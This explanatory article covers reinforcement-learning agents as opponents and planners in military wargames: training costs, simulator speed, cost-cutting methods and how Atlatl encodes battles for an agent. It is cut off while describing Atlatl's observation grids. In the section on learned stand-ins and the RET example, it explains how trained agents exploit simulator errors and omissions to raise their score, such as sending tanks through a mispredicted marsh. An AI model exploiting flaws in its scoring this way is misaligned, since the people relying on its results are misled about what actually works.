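# Reinforcement-learning agents as opponents and planners in military wargames and combat simulations

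## Wargames, combat simulations and agents that learn

Reinforcement-learning agents are computer players that learn by trial and error. They begin with more or less random moves, play a simulated battle many thousands of times, and gradually come to favour the moves that have earned higher scores. Military researchers train them in combat simulations to play the enemy against human officers and to search for plans that a staff might otherwise miss. The work draws on two older traditions, wargaming and the computer modelling of combat, which have overlapping vocabularies. Their practitioners do not always agree on what counts as a game.

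### Games, models and exercises

In a wargame, people, or software standing in for them, make the decisions of opposing sides in a conflict and face the consequences. By custom the friendly side is Blue and the adversary Red. In *Wargames, Exercises, and Analysis*, a memorandum for the US Navy, Perla and Branting (1986) treated players and their decisions as central. They considered wargames well suited to studying how people decide, but rather poorly suited to calculating outcomes. A few dozen officers, umpires and analysts play for a few days without moving any real ships. The game clock can run faster than real time to get through a long war, or slower to give students time to think.

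A live exercise moves actual ships and can occupy thousands of people for several weeks, nearly always in real time. According to Perla and Branting, it costs several orders of magnitude more than a wargame on the same subject. A navy uses the exercise to train its crews and to measure, for example, how quickly they carry out an order or how many targets they engage. It learns less about command, because safety rules and the available sea room limit what commanders can try, even in exercises labelled "free-play".

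A combat simulation is a computer model that works out movement, detection and losses once the sides have given their orders. Nations have long used such models to help decide how to man, train and equip their forces, as Appleget explains in *An Introduction to Wargaming and Modeling and Simulation*. In classical campaign analysis, analysts set out a sequence of engagements, calculate the expected result, then adjust each side's tactics until neither looks foolish. Perla and Branting saw a drawback in this method, since averaging removes luck and repeated adjustment removes blunders and bold gambles. "There are no Chancellorsvilles in campaign analysis," they wrote, referring to the 1863 battle that Robert E. Lee won after dividing his army while facing a larger one.

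The same model can also be used inside a wargame. When the players order an attack, the simulation calculates the losses, and the players must accept them. Wargamers call determining these results adjudication. Other games leave it to an expert umpire, printed tables and dice, or agreement among the players.

Commanders use wargames to train people, try out new concepts and check plans. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* divides these uses into learning games, which give players experience, and analytic games, which give a sponsor information about the players' decisions. It also warns sponsors that a single game can neither predict an outcome nor validate a plan, because no two wargames turn out the same.

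NATO's handbook defines a wargame more strictly than common usage does. People must be "in the loop", and if an automated system makes the decisions, the handbook classes the activity as computer-assisted analysis. By that test, an officer playing against a trained agent is in a wargame, but two trained agents playing each other are not. The distinction has practical consequences. Two agents can replay the same opening ten thousand times, which officers cannot do because they remember the last game. But the replays yield only statistics about a model, and there is no player to ask afterwards why he held back his reserve, which Perla and Branting thought was the main reason to play.

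### Opponents that follow a script

Computer opponents in military simulations have traditionally been scripted agents, which follow rules that people wrote in advance. Suppose a Red tank company guarding a bridge is programmed to attack any weaker Blue unit that comes within three hexes (cells of a hexagonal map grid) and otherwise to hold the bridge. In the first game, a Blue player accidentally moves a reconnaissance platoon within range and loses it. In the second, the player sends the platoon there on purpose, the tanks leave to chase it, and the main Blue force crosses the empty bridge. The trick will work in every later game because the rule does not depend on what happened in earlier ones.

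A programmer can add an exception so that Red does not leave if another Blue unit is within five hexes of the bridge, but the player can then park the main force six hexes away. Frequent players find gaps like this, and from then on they are practising against the program rather than against Red. Scripts still have advantages. They take little compute to run, an instructor can see exactly why the tanks moved, and a careful author can write an enemy's published doctrine into them.

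### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by practising extensively for a score instead of following written rules. Black and Darken (2024), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, describe RL in the standard terms in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*. At each step *t*, the agent is in a state *s*, a description of the situation. It takes an action *a*, receives a numerical reward *r*, and moves to a new state. Its policy, π, gives the probability of each possible action in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

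In a simple example, a Red infantry company is choosing its next action on a hexagonal map. The state includes the company's position and strength, a town three hexes to the east, and a Blue platoon within range to the north. The company has eight actions: move into any of the six neighbouring hexes, stay put, or fire at the platoon. The designer awards 2 points for hitting the platoon and 10 for entering the town. (Atlatl, the simple research simulation that Black and Darken use, scores kills, losses and the holding of urban areas.) An untrained policy might give each action the same probability, one in eight. After some training, it might fire half the time, move east three times in ten, and split the remainder among the other six actions. If the company moves east, its reward for that step is zero. In the new state, it is one hex nearer the town, and the platoon may have moved.

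Whether moving east was a good idea depends on what comes later, so the agent has to maximise a sum over the whole game. The quantity is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward for the first action, r₂ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. E is the expected value, the average over all the ways the game could go. The game can vary because the policy picks actions by probability, the opponent's moves are uncertain and the simulation may include random events.

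Suppose, in the example, that firing earns a guaranteed 2 points and nothing afterwards, while the advance takes three moves and succeeds six times in ten, earning 10 points if it succeeds and none if it fails. With γ at 0.9, the advance is worth 0.6 × 0.9² × 10, or about 4.9, so the company should advance on the town. With γ at 0.5, it is worth 0.6 × 0.5² × 10, or 1.5, so the company should stay where it is and shoot. Designers usually set γ close to 1, since battles are long and the moves that decide them often come early; at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its value. The choice of γ, like the choice of points, looks technical but is a military judgement, so an officer who commissions an agent has reason to ask about both.

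A computer can store the policy for a very small game as a table with one row for each state, but combat has too many states. Ten units on a map of a hundred hexes can stand in up to 10²⁰ arrangements, not counting differences in ammunition or damage. Deep reinforcement learning therefore uses a neural network, a mathematical function with many layers and anywhere from thousands to many millions of adjustable numbers. The network takes a description of the battle as input and outputs a probability for each action. In one common method, a second network predicts the total reward that the agent can expect from each position. The training program then adjusts the first network to make a move more likely in similar positions if it led to more reward than predicted, and less likely if it led to less. The first network can act sensibly in a position it has never encountered if that position resembles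 ones it has, but it can go badly wrong if the resemblance is only superficial.

Reinforcement learning has a strong record in games. Black and Darken list Atari video games, Go, chess, shogi and the computer strategy games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and learned agents reached or passed expert level in some of them. When they wrote, no agent had been shown to outperform people generally in wargaming. In a companion paper for a NATO meeting, Black and Darken (2024) were cautious because competitive games have fixed rules and known variables, while a military scenario can start in many more ways and branch more widely at every turn.

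An agent also needs an opponent. If it trains only against a script, it will learn only how to beat that script, as the Blue player at the bridge did. Self-play avoids this by using copies or earlier versions of the agent as its opponents. The opponents improve with the agent, so the games stay close enough for it to learn from them, even at the start, when both sides play almost at random. No human expert has to play millions of games. The chess and shogi program on Black and Darken's list learned this way from little more than the rules. However, self-play does not ensure that the agent has met the kind of opponent it will face later, because a weakness shared by all the copies can go unexploited throughout training.

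### Where a course of action arises

A military staff plays a wargame, or ought to, each time it plans an operation, and it doesn't need a learning agent to do so. The US Marine Corps plans in six steps: problem framing, course-of-action development, the course-of-action war game, comparison and decision, orders development, and transition to the units that will carry out the orders. A course of action (COA) is one candidate plan for accomplishing the mission. The staff develops several, which must differ from one another and address all the tasks, according to a summary of the steps in the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*. For example, one COA might be to force a crossing at a bridge, and another to cross the river upstream at night.

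The staff then wargames each plan against the enemy's likely responses. Typically one officer states the Blue action, another, playing Red, gives a reaction, and Blue responds with a counteraction, while someone records where the plan failed. This produces branches (alternatives prepared for particular turns of events) and sequels (operations to follow the present one). The staff next briefs the commander on each plan's advantages and disadvantages, the changes the staff suggests and, in many cases, the enemy plans it played against, as Marine Corps University's *5-50 COA WG Brief* describes. It compares the plans by criteria set beforehand, and the commander decides.

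In practice, the wargame is a weak step in the US Army's planning process. In *War-Gaming*, Schuler, an Army captain, called it the least understood part of that process and said that units seldom exercise it. Black and Darken complain that staffs assess their own plan at length but give very little attention to how an adversary with different aims might respond. They cite the strategist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would not occur to him. An agent that has learned only from play, with its own goals and without years of absorbing Blue's habits, might come up with some of those things.

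That is the best argument for learned agents in planning, but it has a limit that Perla and Branting had already noticed in campaign analysis. It is very hard to learn from a model anything that its builders left out. An agent may discover a surprising use of the river crossing, but if the simulation has no mud, it will never discover that the far bank is too soft for tanks.

### Who is asking, and for what

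The most detailed public request came from the US Air Force. On 23 November 2025 its planning directorate, Air Force Futures, published *HAF/A5 Advanced Wargaming and Simulation Technologies for Integrated Force Design* (2025), a request for information that asks companies what they could supply without committing the service to buy anything. DefenseScoop's *Air Force aiming to turbocharge wargaming with AI* (2025) summed up the familiar complaints behind the request, that traditional wargames are slow, expensive, hard to replicate and analytically weak.

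*Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the service wanted artificial-intelligence agents to represent "every entity" in a battle. The Air Force's request uses that phrase to describe the simulation, in which every entity is to be an autonomous agent that reacts to events as they happen. A supplier could meet this requirement without training anything, for example with a scripted truck that reroutes when a bridge falls. The request asks for reinforcement learning under a separate heading, to build agents "capable of simulating realistic adversary behavior" that can play against one person, a team or another agent.

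The Air Force also wants two capabilities that matter for learned agents. The first is simulation at up to 10,000 times real time, which would run a thirty-day campaign in a little over four minutes. The second is a set of tools that help planners generate, evaluate and refine courses of action, and rank them by risk and by the resources they require. Large language models have a smaller role, drafting tasking orders and transcribing what commanders say. The service asked companies for examples of reinforcement learning in an adaptive opponent or in tools that help develop courses of action.

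The request has not led directly to a purchase. In an update on 14 April 2026, the Air Force told industry that it did not intend to ask for proposals for the time being. By then it was using its own system, WarMatrix, whose name also appears in the request's title. WarMatrix was first used in a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026 and had more than 150 participants. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) describes software that speeds up analysis while people remain in charge of planning and adjudication. It does not mention a learned opponent.

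The US Air Force's research laboratory lists "advanced wargaming agents" among ten technical areas in a call for work on command and control, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. US Marines are among the players due to face an AI-controlled adversary in a tournament, Harper (2026) reported in October in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*. China's armed forces, which have little recent combat to learn from, have also turned to AI for wargaming. Black and Darken describe AlphaWar, a Chinese wargaming system inspired by DeepMind's StarCraft II player, and Mozi, a joint-operations simulation used both to educate officers and to train agents.

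On 30 November 2026, a year after the request, Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said the service planned to apply the same tools to Blue and Red. Losey (2026) reported in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that Niewood conceded wargamers do not really know how to represent the fog of war, even on their own side, and suggested that AI "personas" of commanders and operators might help. He also expected adversaries to think differently from Americans and perhaps to work under different guardrails.

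Reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards whatever scores best in the simulation, so on its own it does not quite produce personas or realistic adversaries. A real enemy commander may be cautious, badly informed or bound by doctrine. To reproduce such a commander, a developer has to add a reward that reflects the enemy's aims, restrict the agent to moves the enemy's doctrine would allow, or use records of how the enemy's officers have played. A language-model agent, which uses a large language model to make decisions and usually has no training inside the simulation, can take on a persona from a written description, but the description does not make it good at fighting the battle.

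## Checking whether training is affordable in a given simulation

A reinforcement-learning agent has to practise inside the simulation, so its sponsor has to pay for the computers that run it. Whether the sponsor can afford this depends mainly on throughput, the number of simulated steps or games that a computer system can run in a given time. A rough estimate of the cost needs only three numbers and is worth making before anyone designs a network or writes a reward function.

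### The arithmetic of training time

The three numbers fit together as follows:

training time = games needed × time per game ÷ copies running at once

Suppose a scenario covers 24 hours of fighting and the simulation runs at ten times real time, so one game takes 2.4 hours. A million games then take 2.4 million hours of computing, or 100 days with 1,000 copies of the simulation running in parallel. A patient sponsor might accept that for one attempt, but developers rarely get the reward right the first time, and each correction means more training. If the agent needs 163 million games, as one recent board-game agent did, training on the same 1,000 copies would take about 45 years.

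Speed changes the picture more than anything else in the example:

| Simulation speed | One 24-hour game | 1 million games, 1,000 copies | 163 million games, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × real time | 2.4 hours | 100 days | about 45 years |
| 100 × real time | 14 minutes | 10 days | about 4.5 years |
| 10,000 × real time | 9 seconds | 2.4 hours | 16 days |

The last row uses the highest speed that the US Air Force mentioned in its request to industry.

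Running more copies of the simulation shortens training but does not make it cheaper. If each copy occupies one processor core, and a core rents for 5 cents an hour (an assumed price), a million games at ten times real time cost $120,000 and 163 million cost nearly $20 million, whether 1,000 copies play them or 10,000. There is also a limit to how far extra copies can make up for a slow simulation, because the agent has to improve between games. If a million copies played one game each, a policy that had barely begun to learn would play all of them.

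### How many games earlier agents needed

The number of games is the hardest of the three to know in advance, and past projects give only a rough guide. The best-documented recent case is Ataraxos, an agent for Stratego, a board wargame in which each player hides the ranks of 40 pieces. It learned by self-play and in 2025 beat the game's most decorated human player. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, report that it played 163 million games in one week on 16 Nvidia H100 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Four more GPUs ran for four days to train a second network, which predicts the ranks of the opponent's hidden pieces. The whole run cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices.

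That price depended on a fast simulator. The team wrote its own GPU version of Stratego, aiming for roughly 10 million board updates a second. Over the week, training averaged about 344,000 moves, or 270 finished games, per second. The simulator could have run much faster, so most of the time presumably went to running and adjusting the neural networks. In military applications, the simulator is more often the bottleneck.

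DeepNash, an earlier Stratego agent from Google DeepMind, played about 5.5 billion games, 34 times as many as Ataraxos. One of its developers recalled that it trained on 1,024 nodes of Google's TPU chips for two to three months. Sokota and colleagues estimate that this run cost $3 million to $4.5 million. That is roughly $550 to $800 per million games, compared with about $50 for Ataraxos. Part of the saving came from cheaper games, but Ataraxos also learned more from each one. For example, it trained only on moves it judged much better or much worse than expected, which made each round of training about 2.5 times faster.

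Developers of earlier agents for commercial video games made up for slow simulators with more hardware. In 2018 OpenAI Five, which played the team battle game Dota 2, used 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores to play about 180 years of the game a day, so each core averaged about half the speed of a human match. One version played more than 5,000 years of Dota in four weeks of training. In 2019 DeepMind trained the twelve agents behind AlphaStar, its StarCraft II player, for 44 days, using 32 TPUs for each.

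An agent with a narrower job needs far fewer games. In *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, Chance, Pender and colleagues at the British consultancy Frazer-Nash trained Red aircraft and ground forces to stop an advance on two bridges by a Blue force that did not learn. After 17,587 games, Red won 91% of the time. Training and testing together took 16 hours on one rented machine with eight virtual cores and one GPU.

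*Peering Through the Fog of War* (Park, Logie and colleagues, 2022) describes a US Army project that trained an agent to command the Blue side in a brigade-level attack against a human-written enemy plan. Training took about a million battles, run on 100 parallel workers over two weeks.

| Agent | Opponent in training | Games | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red force at the bridges (Chance and colleagues) | Blue force that does not learn | 17,587 | one rented machine, 16 hours |
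| Blue commander (Park and colleagues) | one written enemy plan | about 1 million | 100 workers, two weeks |
| Ataraxos (Sokota and colleagues) | itself | 163 million | 16 GPUs for a week, 4 for four days |
| DeepNash (Sokota and colleagues) | itself | about 5.5 billion | 1,024 TPU nodes, two to three months |

These games differ in too many ways for the table to predict how many training games a particular scenario will need. Still, the two agents that faced an opponent with a fixed plan needed far fewer games than the two that had to play well against any opponent. Officers will look for weaknesses in a Red opponent, so a sponsor who wants one for them should budget from the lower half of the table.

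### What slows military simulations down

Most military simulations were not designed for training agents. Researchers at the US Army's research laboratory looked for one that could run faster than real time, run as many copies across several machines, and vary the starting conditions so that the agent would not memorize a single battle. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes their difficulty finding all of this in one product. The researchers eventually adapted StarCraft II and a military simulation called OpSim.

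An agent needs to give orders during the game while the simulation runs at full speed. The Joint Conflict and Tactical Simulation (JCATS), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has two modes, and neither allows both. In the interactive mode, a person watches a map and gives orders, and the program slows down so that the person can keep up. In the batch mode, it runs at full speed but follows plan files written beforehand, and nobody can change the orders once the game has begun.

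*AI-Enabled Conflict Simulation*, part of the documentation for Livermore's Abmarl training library, describes a connection Livermore's engineers built that gives a learning program both. They ran 256 copies of the simulation for ten days and collected 136 million steps, or about 157 steps a second in all and 0.6 per copy. Each step covered 50 seconds of simulated time, so a copy ran at roughly 30 times real time. The task was only to steer one infantry unit through a maze of buildings and fences. The unit was heading the right way after an hour, but the engineers let the run continue to test their system. At the same rate, the 208 billion steps in Ataraxos's training would take about 42 years.

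Command: Modern Operations, a commercial simulation with users in the US and British armed forces, can run without its graphics, which training requires. Chance and colleagues needed the professional edition for their work, and they call the licence fees a key limitation. They trained an agent for a coastal-defence scenario on three copies of the simulation at 85 steps a second, and 10.8 million steps took about a day and a half. Del Rio, Szehr and Antonucci, who also connected learning algorithms to Command, warn in the *Journal of Aerospace Information Systems* that realistic warfare simulations often respond so slowly that training takes impractically long.

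The Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), is widely used for air warfare studies and has fewer obvious barriers to training than JCATS. According to AFRL's *DISTA AFSIM General Handout 2022* (2024), the same scenario can run in real time or "constructively", with no people operating the units. AFSIM can also connect to other simulations through two networking standards, DIS and HLA. These connections help when pilots in several simulators share a battle, but a training run should avoid DIS because it is designed for simulations that run in real time.

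Speed remains a problem even so. DARPA's *A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy* (2023) reports that training autonomous systems in simulations such as AFSIM takes millions of episodes and months, sometimes years. RAND's *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) linked AFSIM to open-source learning software for very simplified missions against air defences. The agents learned to co-operate, with strike aircraft exploiting jammers and decoys. But the researchers could not tell how much computing a realistic case would take, with dozens of aircraft facing dozens of missile batteries.

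The number of units affects simulation speed because each added unit can detect, shoot at or obstruct the others. In *Scalable Semantic Non-Markovian Simulation Proxy for Reinforcement Learning*, Mukherji, Parkar and colleagues (2023) compared the speed of AFSIM and StarCraft II using units that acted at random. AFSIM was generally faster with five units per side, but with twenty it fell behind as the units took more actions. The researchers attribute this slowdown to AFSIM's high fidelity.

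A simulation can also run much more slowly in training than its advertised speed suggests. Cole Engineering Services built OpSim so that staff at a command post could compare plans, which requires at least 30 runs of one Blue plan against one Red plan in under five minutes. OpSim can run a five-hour brigade battle 270 times in under three seconds. Park and colleagues put its speed at more than 100,000 times real time. At that rate, one battle takes about 0.2 seconds, and a single copy could run a million in about two days. In training, however, a million battles took 100 workers two weeks, or about two minutes per battle for each worker.

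Much of the gap probably comes from work that a plan comparison does not involve. At each of roughly 300 steps, the battle stops while the software turns the situation into 481 numbers, runs the network to choose an action and sends the results to the program that adjusts the network. A supplier's figure for simulation speed leaves out this work, so a sponsor should ask for the number of steps per second with an agent attached, on the computers and under the licences the project will use. An untrained agent that moves at random is enough for this test.

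According to DefenseScoop, the system the Air Force has requested must scale to tens of thousands of entities, use "physics-based adjudication", and either connect to AFSIM and similar tools or work like them. If 20,000 entities each updated once per simulated second, running at 10,000 times real time would require 200 million updates a second, each involving some physics, not counting the computation for the agents' decisions. An event-driven simulation would need fewer updates because it calculates only when something happens, but it would save less during battles, when many things happen at once.

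### Ways to cut the cost, and what they lose

#### A simpler model

The most direct remedy is to train in a simpler simulation. Chance and colleagues trained the Red force at the bridges in the Rapid Exploratory Modelling Toolset (RET), an open-source model that Frazer-Nash developed. RET reached 735 steps a second across 128 copies, against 85 across three copies of Command. The scenarios also differed, so the two speeds are not directly comparable, but Command completed more steps per copy. RET's advantage came from the number of copies the team could run, so throughput depends as much on the licence terms as on the code.

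RET leaves out fuel, food, fatigue, morale and maintenance, among other things. Its agent learned to hold aircraft at the edge of Blue's missile range until all those assigned to attack the air defences could strike together. Because RET does not model fuel, waiting has almost no downside. The tactic might still be sound, but a planner cannot use RET to check whether the aircraft would have enough fuel to get home. Chance and colleagues intended RET for use alongside a more detailed tool such as Command.

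Mukherji and colleagues replaced the simulator with a set of logical rules, such as one that lets a unit move down if the cell below is not blocked. Their program, PyReason, ran up to nearly a thousand times faster than AFSIM and StarCraft II, although AFSIM was about as fast when each unit took only a few actions. Policies trained in PyReason also worked in the original simulators. With five agents a side, one policy won 79.4% of 500 games in PyReason, 78.8% in StarCraft II and 79.0% in AFSIM.

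That result is limited because the game was a race to the enemy's base on an eight-by-eight grid, and the team had built the same game inside all three programs. Shooting appeared only in a later version that ran in PyReason alone, so the transfer did not test a policy against AFSIM's weapon models. The experiment shows that a policy can move between programs when the game stays the same, but a planner would also want to know what happens when the physics changes.

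#### A rewritten simulator

Ataraxos's simulator reproduces all the rules of competitive Stratego, so it loses no fidelity. One rule limits how long a piece may chase another, so the simulator has to keep a history of each board. It saves time and memory by recalculating information when needed instead of storing it, and by restarting each board as soon as its game ends. It can also restart from the middle of a game, which the agent needs to look ahead when it plays.

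A combat simulation would be much harder to convert to run on a GPU. A GPU is fast when it performs the same operation on thousands of boards at once. JCATS and OpSim jump from one event to the next, so at any moment one copy may be calculating a missile's flight and another a truck's route. A rewrite that drops the parts that don't suit a GPU ends up as a simpler model, with the losses already described. If it keeps them, the sponsor owns a second large program, and someone must check it against the first whenever either changes. Officers who trust AFSIM after years of use would also need a reason to trust its replacement.

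Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now*, a summary of an Ars Technica article from October 2026, notes that military conflicts usually lack fixed rules and clear winners. The team replies that work on any real problem starts with a simplified model. Every wargame also relies on a simplified model, but one simple enough to run at that speed may leave out what the commander is worried about.

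#### A learned stand-in

Developers can also train a neural network to imitate a slow simulator. They record runs of the simulator, and the network learns to predict each situation from the previous one and the orders given. Once it predicts well enough, the agent trains in the network, which can process thousands of games in parallel on a GPU, instead of in the simulator. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020) includes this approach in its survey of methods for wargames, under the name "learned forward models".

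In the invented 24-hour scenario, 1,000 copies of the original simulator could record 10,000 games in a day. At that rate, 163 million games would take about 45 years. If each game has 1,440 one-minute steps and the stand-in predicts 100,000 steps a second, the same number of games would take it about 27 days. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a stand-in is appealing when the simulator is slow.

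The stand-in's errors build up over a game. If it has a 99% chance of predicting each step correctly, and a mistake is never corrected, only 37% of its games will still be right after 100 steps. Training makes this worse because the agent learns to exploit errors that raise its score. If the network's training data includes few tanks crossing a marsh and it predicts that they move at full speed, the agent will learn to send its tanks through the marsh. Developers can reduce the problem by periodically running the agent's latest policy in the real simulator and retraining the stand-in on the recorded games, though this uses some of the slow simulator's time. The stand-in also inherits the simulator's omissions, so it can be no more faithful than the simulator.

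#### Practice in a simple model, then transfer

With transfer learning, the agent does most of its practice in a fast model and finishes in an accurate one. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for StarCraft by Abstract Forward Models and Transfer Learning* (2019) argues for this approach. Developers usually build simulators to resemble the real thing as closely as possible, with little thought for training, so the researchers trained an agent in a small, abstract version of StarCraft that ran faster and grew harder smoothly. They then transferred its policy to the full game. They also examined how the fidelity of the abstract version affects the result.

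According to *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023), most air-combat studies have produced agents that work only in the environment where they trained, and pilots cannot use them in their own training simulators. The proposed solution is to transfer what an agent learns in one simulation to another.

The final stage of training still has to run in the accurate simulator. If an agent plays 99% of its 163 million games in the fast model, the remaining 1.6 million would occupy the 1,000 copies in the invented example for about 163 days. The agent may also struggle to drop habits it formed in the fast model. If that model leaves out fuel, for example, the agent has to unlearn its long waits, and it may not do so if the final stage is short.

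Livermore's engineers used their simple model only to find out what the agent should observe and how to reward it. The model reproduced the JCATS maze as a 20-by-20 grid and ran 300 times faster. When the unit could see its surroundings, it learned the grid in 132,000 steps. When it knew only its own position, it needed 2.5 million steps, which a change in the reward cut to 300,000. Letting the unit see its surroundings would have been difficult to implement through the JCATS connection, so the engineers took the settings from the position-only version with the changed reward and trained the agent again in JCATS. Because they carried over settings and not a trained policy, the agent could not learn anything false from the grid's crude terrain, though the terrain could waste some of the engineers' time.

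#### Fewer decisions per game

An agent can also decide less often. In Black's dissertation, *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), a commander agent chooses one of nine options every 40 phases. Each choice sets an operating area, and scripted subordinates handle everything else until the next decision. In a 400-phase game, the commander would make ten decisions instead of 400.

Making decisions less often does little for a program that spends most of its time on physics, because the simulator still has to calculate all 400 phases. It helps more when most of the time goes to stopping the battle and consulting the network, as is probably the case with OpSim. It can also reduce the number of games needed, because it is easier to learn which of ten decisions won the battle than which of 400. But the commander cannot react to anything that happens between decisions. If Red breaks through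 in the third phase, the scripts must handle it until the commander's next decision, 37 phases later. The interval should therefore depend on how quickly a real commander could learn of an event and issue new orders. Lengthening it only to save money changes the military problem.

#### A head start from human games

The early part of training is often the most wasteful. *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io* describes an agent for a browser strategy game. On a full-size board, an agent that moves at random almost never captures the enemy general, so it almost never receives the win signal it needs to learn from. Because the project had little computing power, it first trained its network to imitate people, using 16,320 games between strong players (about 9 million moves) selected from 347,000 recorded matches.

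Military projects seldom have such records. Staffs do not usually store their wargames as files a network can read, and records of real operations are scarcer still. Zhang and colleagues point out that very few missions have been flown against air defences, compared with the amount of data modern machine learning uses, and that virtually all of them succeeded. A network that imitated those missions would have almost no examples of failure.

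## Turning the battle into observations, actions and rewards

A neural network cannot read a map or an operation order, so developers have to describe the battle to it in numbers (the observation). Before training, they also have to choose the actions it can pick from and the results that earn a reward. If any of these choices is wrong, a fast simulation won't make up for it, because the agent will just practise the wrong thing more often.

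Atlatl, Darken's research simulation, illustrates these choices. It is simple enough to describe almost completely, and several projects have trained agents in it. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes the wider field as still scattered across many environments, from air-combat simulators to the board game Risk, which makes results hard to compare.

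### Atlatl's map, units and score

Atlatl is a turn-based game on a map of hexagons. Blue moves all its units in one phase, and Red does the same in the next. *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning* (Cannon and Goericke, 2021) describes four types of unit (infantry, mechanised infantry, armour and artillery) and five types of terrain (clear, rough, marsh, urban and water). In its turn, a unit either moves or shoots. Infantry moves one hexagon, and armour can cross two clear ones. Artillery can fire at targets two hexagons away, while every other type has to be next to its target.

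Combat involves no dice. Every unit starts with 100 strength points, and one formula gives the damage from each attack:

damage = attacker's strength × firepower × terrain factor × 0.5

Firepower depends on the types of the two units, and the terrain factor depends on the defender's type and the ground it occupies. A full-strength infantry unit takes 50 points off another infantry unit in the open, or 25 if the defender is in a town. Atlatl removes any unit that falls below 50.

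These few rules are enough for an agent to learn the familiar tactic of massing its forces, though nobody wrote that principle into the program. Suppose a single Blue infantry unit approaches a Red one. Red shoots first and cuts it to 50 points. Blue fires back at half strength and does only 25 points of damage, and Red's next shot finishes it off. If two Blue units arrive in the same turn, Red can hit only one of them. Together they then do 75 points of damage, which eliminates Red.

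Atlatl keeps score from Blue's side. In the version that Black and Darken use, Blue gains a point for each strength point Red loses and loses one for each of its own. If a unit is eliminated, its remaining strength is also added to the other side's score. Cities, which are urban hexagons, are together worth 24 points per phase to whoever controls them. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) gives the example of a map with two cities, each worth 12 points. A side takes a city by moving a unit onto it and keeps it after the unit leaves, until an enemy unit enters.

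The scoring rule sets the value of soldiers relative to territory. A full-strength unit is worth 100 points. If Blue takes the only city from Red, Blue gains 24 points a phase and Red stops earning 24, a swing of 48. Holding the city for a little over two phases therefore makes up for losing a full-strength unit to take it. A commander might or might not accept that trade, but whoever set the city's value at 24 points made it worthwhile under the scoring rule.

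### Pass-Agg, the scripted opponent

In Black's experiments, the learning agents practised against a scripted agent called Pass-Agg, short for "passive" and "aggressive". According to *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, Pass-Agg first adds up each side's strength. If its side is at least as strong as the enemy, it takes the offensive. Otherwise, it defends.

It then deals with each of its units in turn. A unit with an enemy in range attacks, choosing at random if there are several. If there is no target, the script scores every hexagon the unit could occupy next, including its current one, and picks the lowest. On the offensive, the score is the distance to the nearest enemy plus the distance to the nearest city. On the defensive, it is only the distance to the nearest city.

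Pass-Agg heads for the enemy and the city when it is strong, and falls back on the city when it is weak. It has no rule for making two units arrive together, for staying out of range until the rest catch up, or for detecting that the game is about to end. On small maps, the learned agent in *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning* (Black and Darken, 2024) scored almost twice as much as Pass-Agg, or more, so the paper's description of Pass-Agg's scores as regularly near-optimal is too generous there. Pass-Agg is one of many scripts in Atlatl. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (2025) used 16 of them as opponents and found several hard to beat.

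### Choosing for one unit at a time

Black's agents commanded only infantry, so each unit had seven choices, which were the six neighbouring hexagons and doing nothing. Choosing an empty hexagon moved the unit there, and choosing one with an enemy in it attacked that enemy, so the network did not need separate outputs for moving and shooting.

With seven choices per unit, two units have 49 possible combinations of orders, and twelve have 7¹², or about 13.8 billion, for a single turn on a small map. A network that chose a complete set of orders as a single action would need an output for each combination.

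Atlatl avoids this by taking orders for one unit at a time. The network chooses among seven actions for the first unit, and Atlatl carries out the order before the network chooses for the second, so the second choice can take the first unit's new position into account. Twelve units require twelve of these choices. All 13.8 billion combinations are still possible, but the agent never has to choose among them at once, and it can learn to advance the second unit when the first has just advanced.

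This method has drawbacks. Atlatl fixes the order in which units act when the scenario is set up, so the agent, unlike a real commander, cannot choose which unit shoots first. The agent must also make more decisions per game, which makes it harder to learn which ones mattered. Black's scenarios on a 12 by 12 map lasted 48 phases, half of them Blue's, so an agent with twelve units might make 288 decisions before the final score.

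The list of actions also has to suit the units. Cannon and Goericke's agents had 19 choices, because armour can move two hexagons and artillery can fire that far. Infantry can use only seven of them, and a unit stayed where it was if the network picked any other. An untrained infantry agent choosing among all 19 with equal probability would waste nearly two-thirds of its turns, on top of any moves that terrain or other units blocked. Twelve units with 19 choices each would have about 2.2 quadrillion combinations of actions.

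### What the agent can see

Atlatl's standard observation is a stack of 18 grids, each the size of the map. One grid marks the unit whose turn it is, another marks that unit's legal moves, and a third marks the friendly units still to move. Two grids hold the strengths of the Blue and Red units. Four mark unit types, five mark terrain, and two mark which side controls each city. The last two grids hold the phase of the game and the score, each as a single number repeated in every cell.

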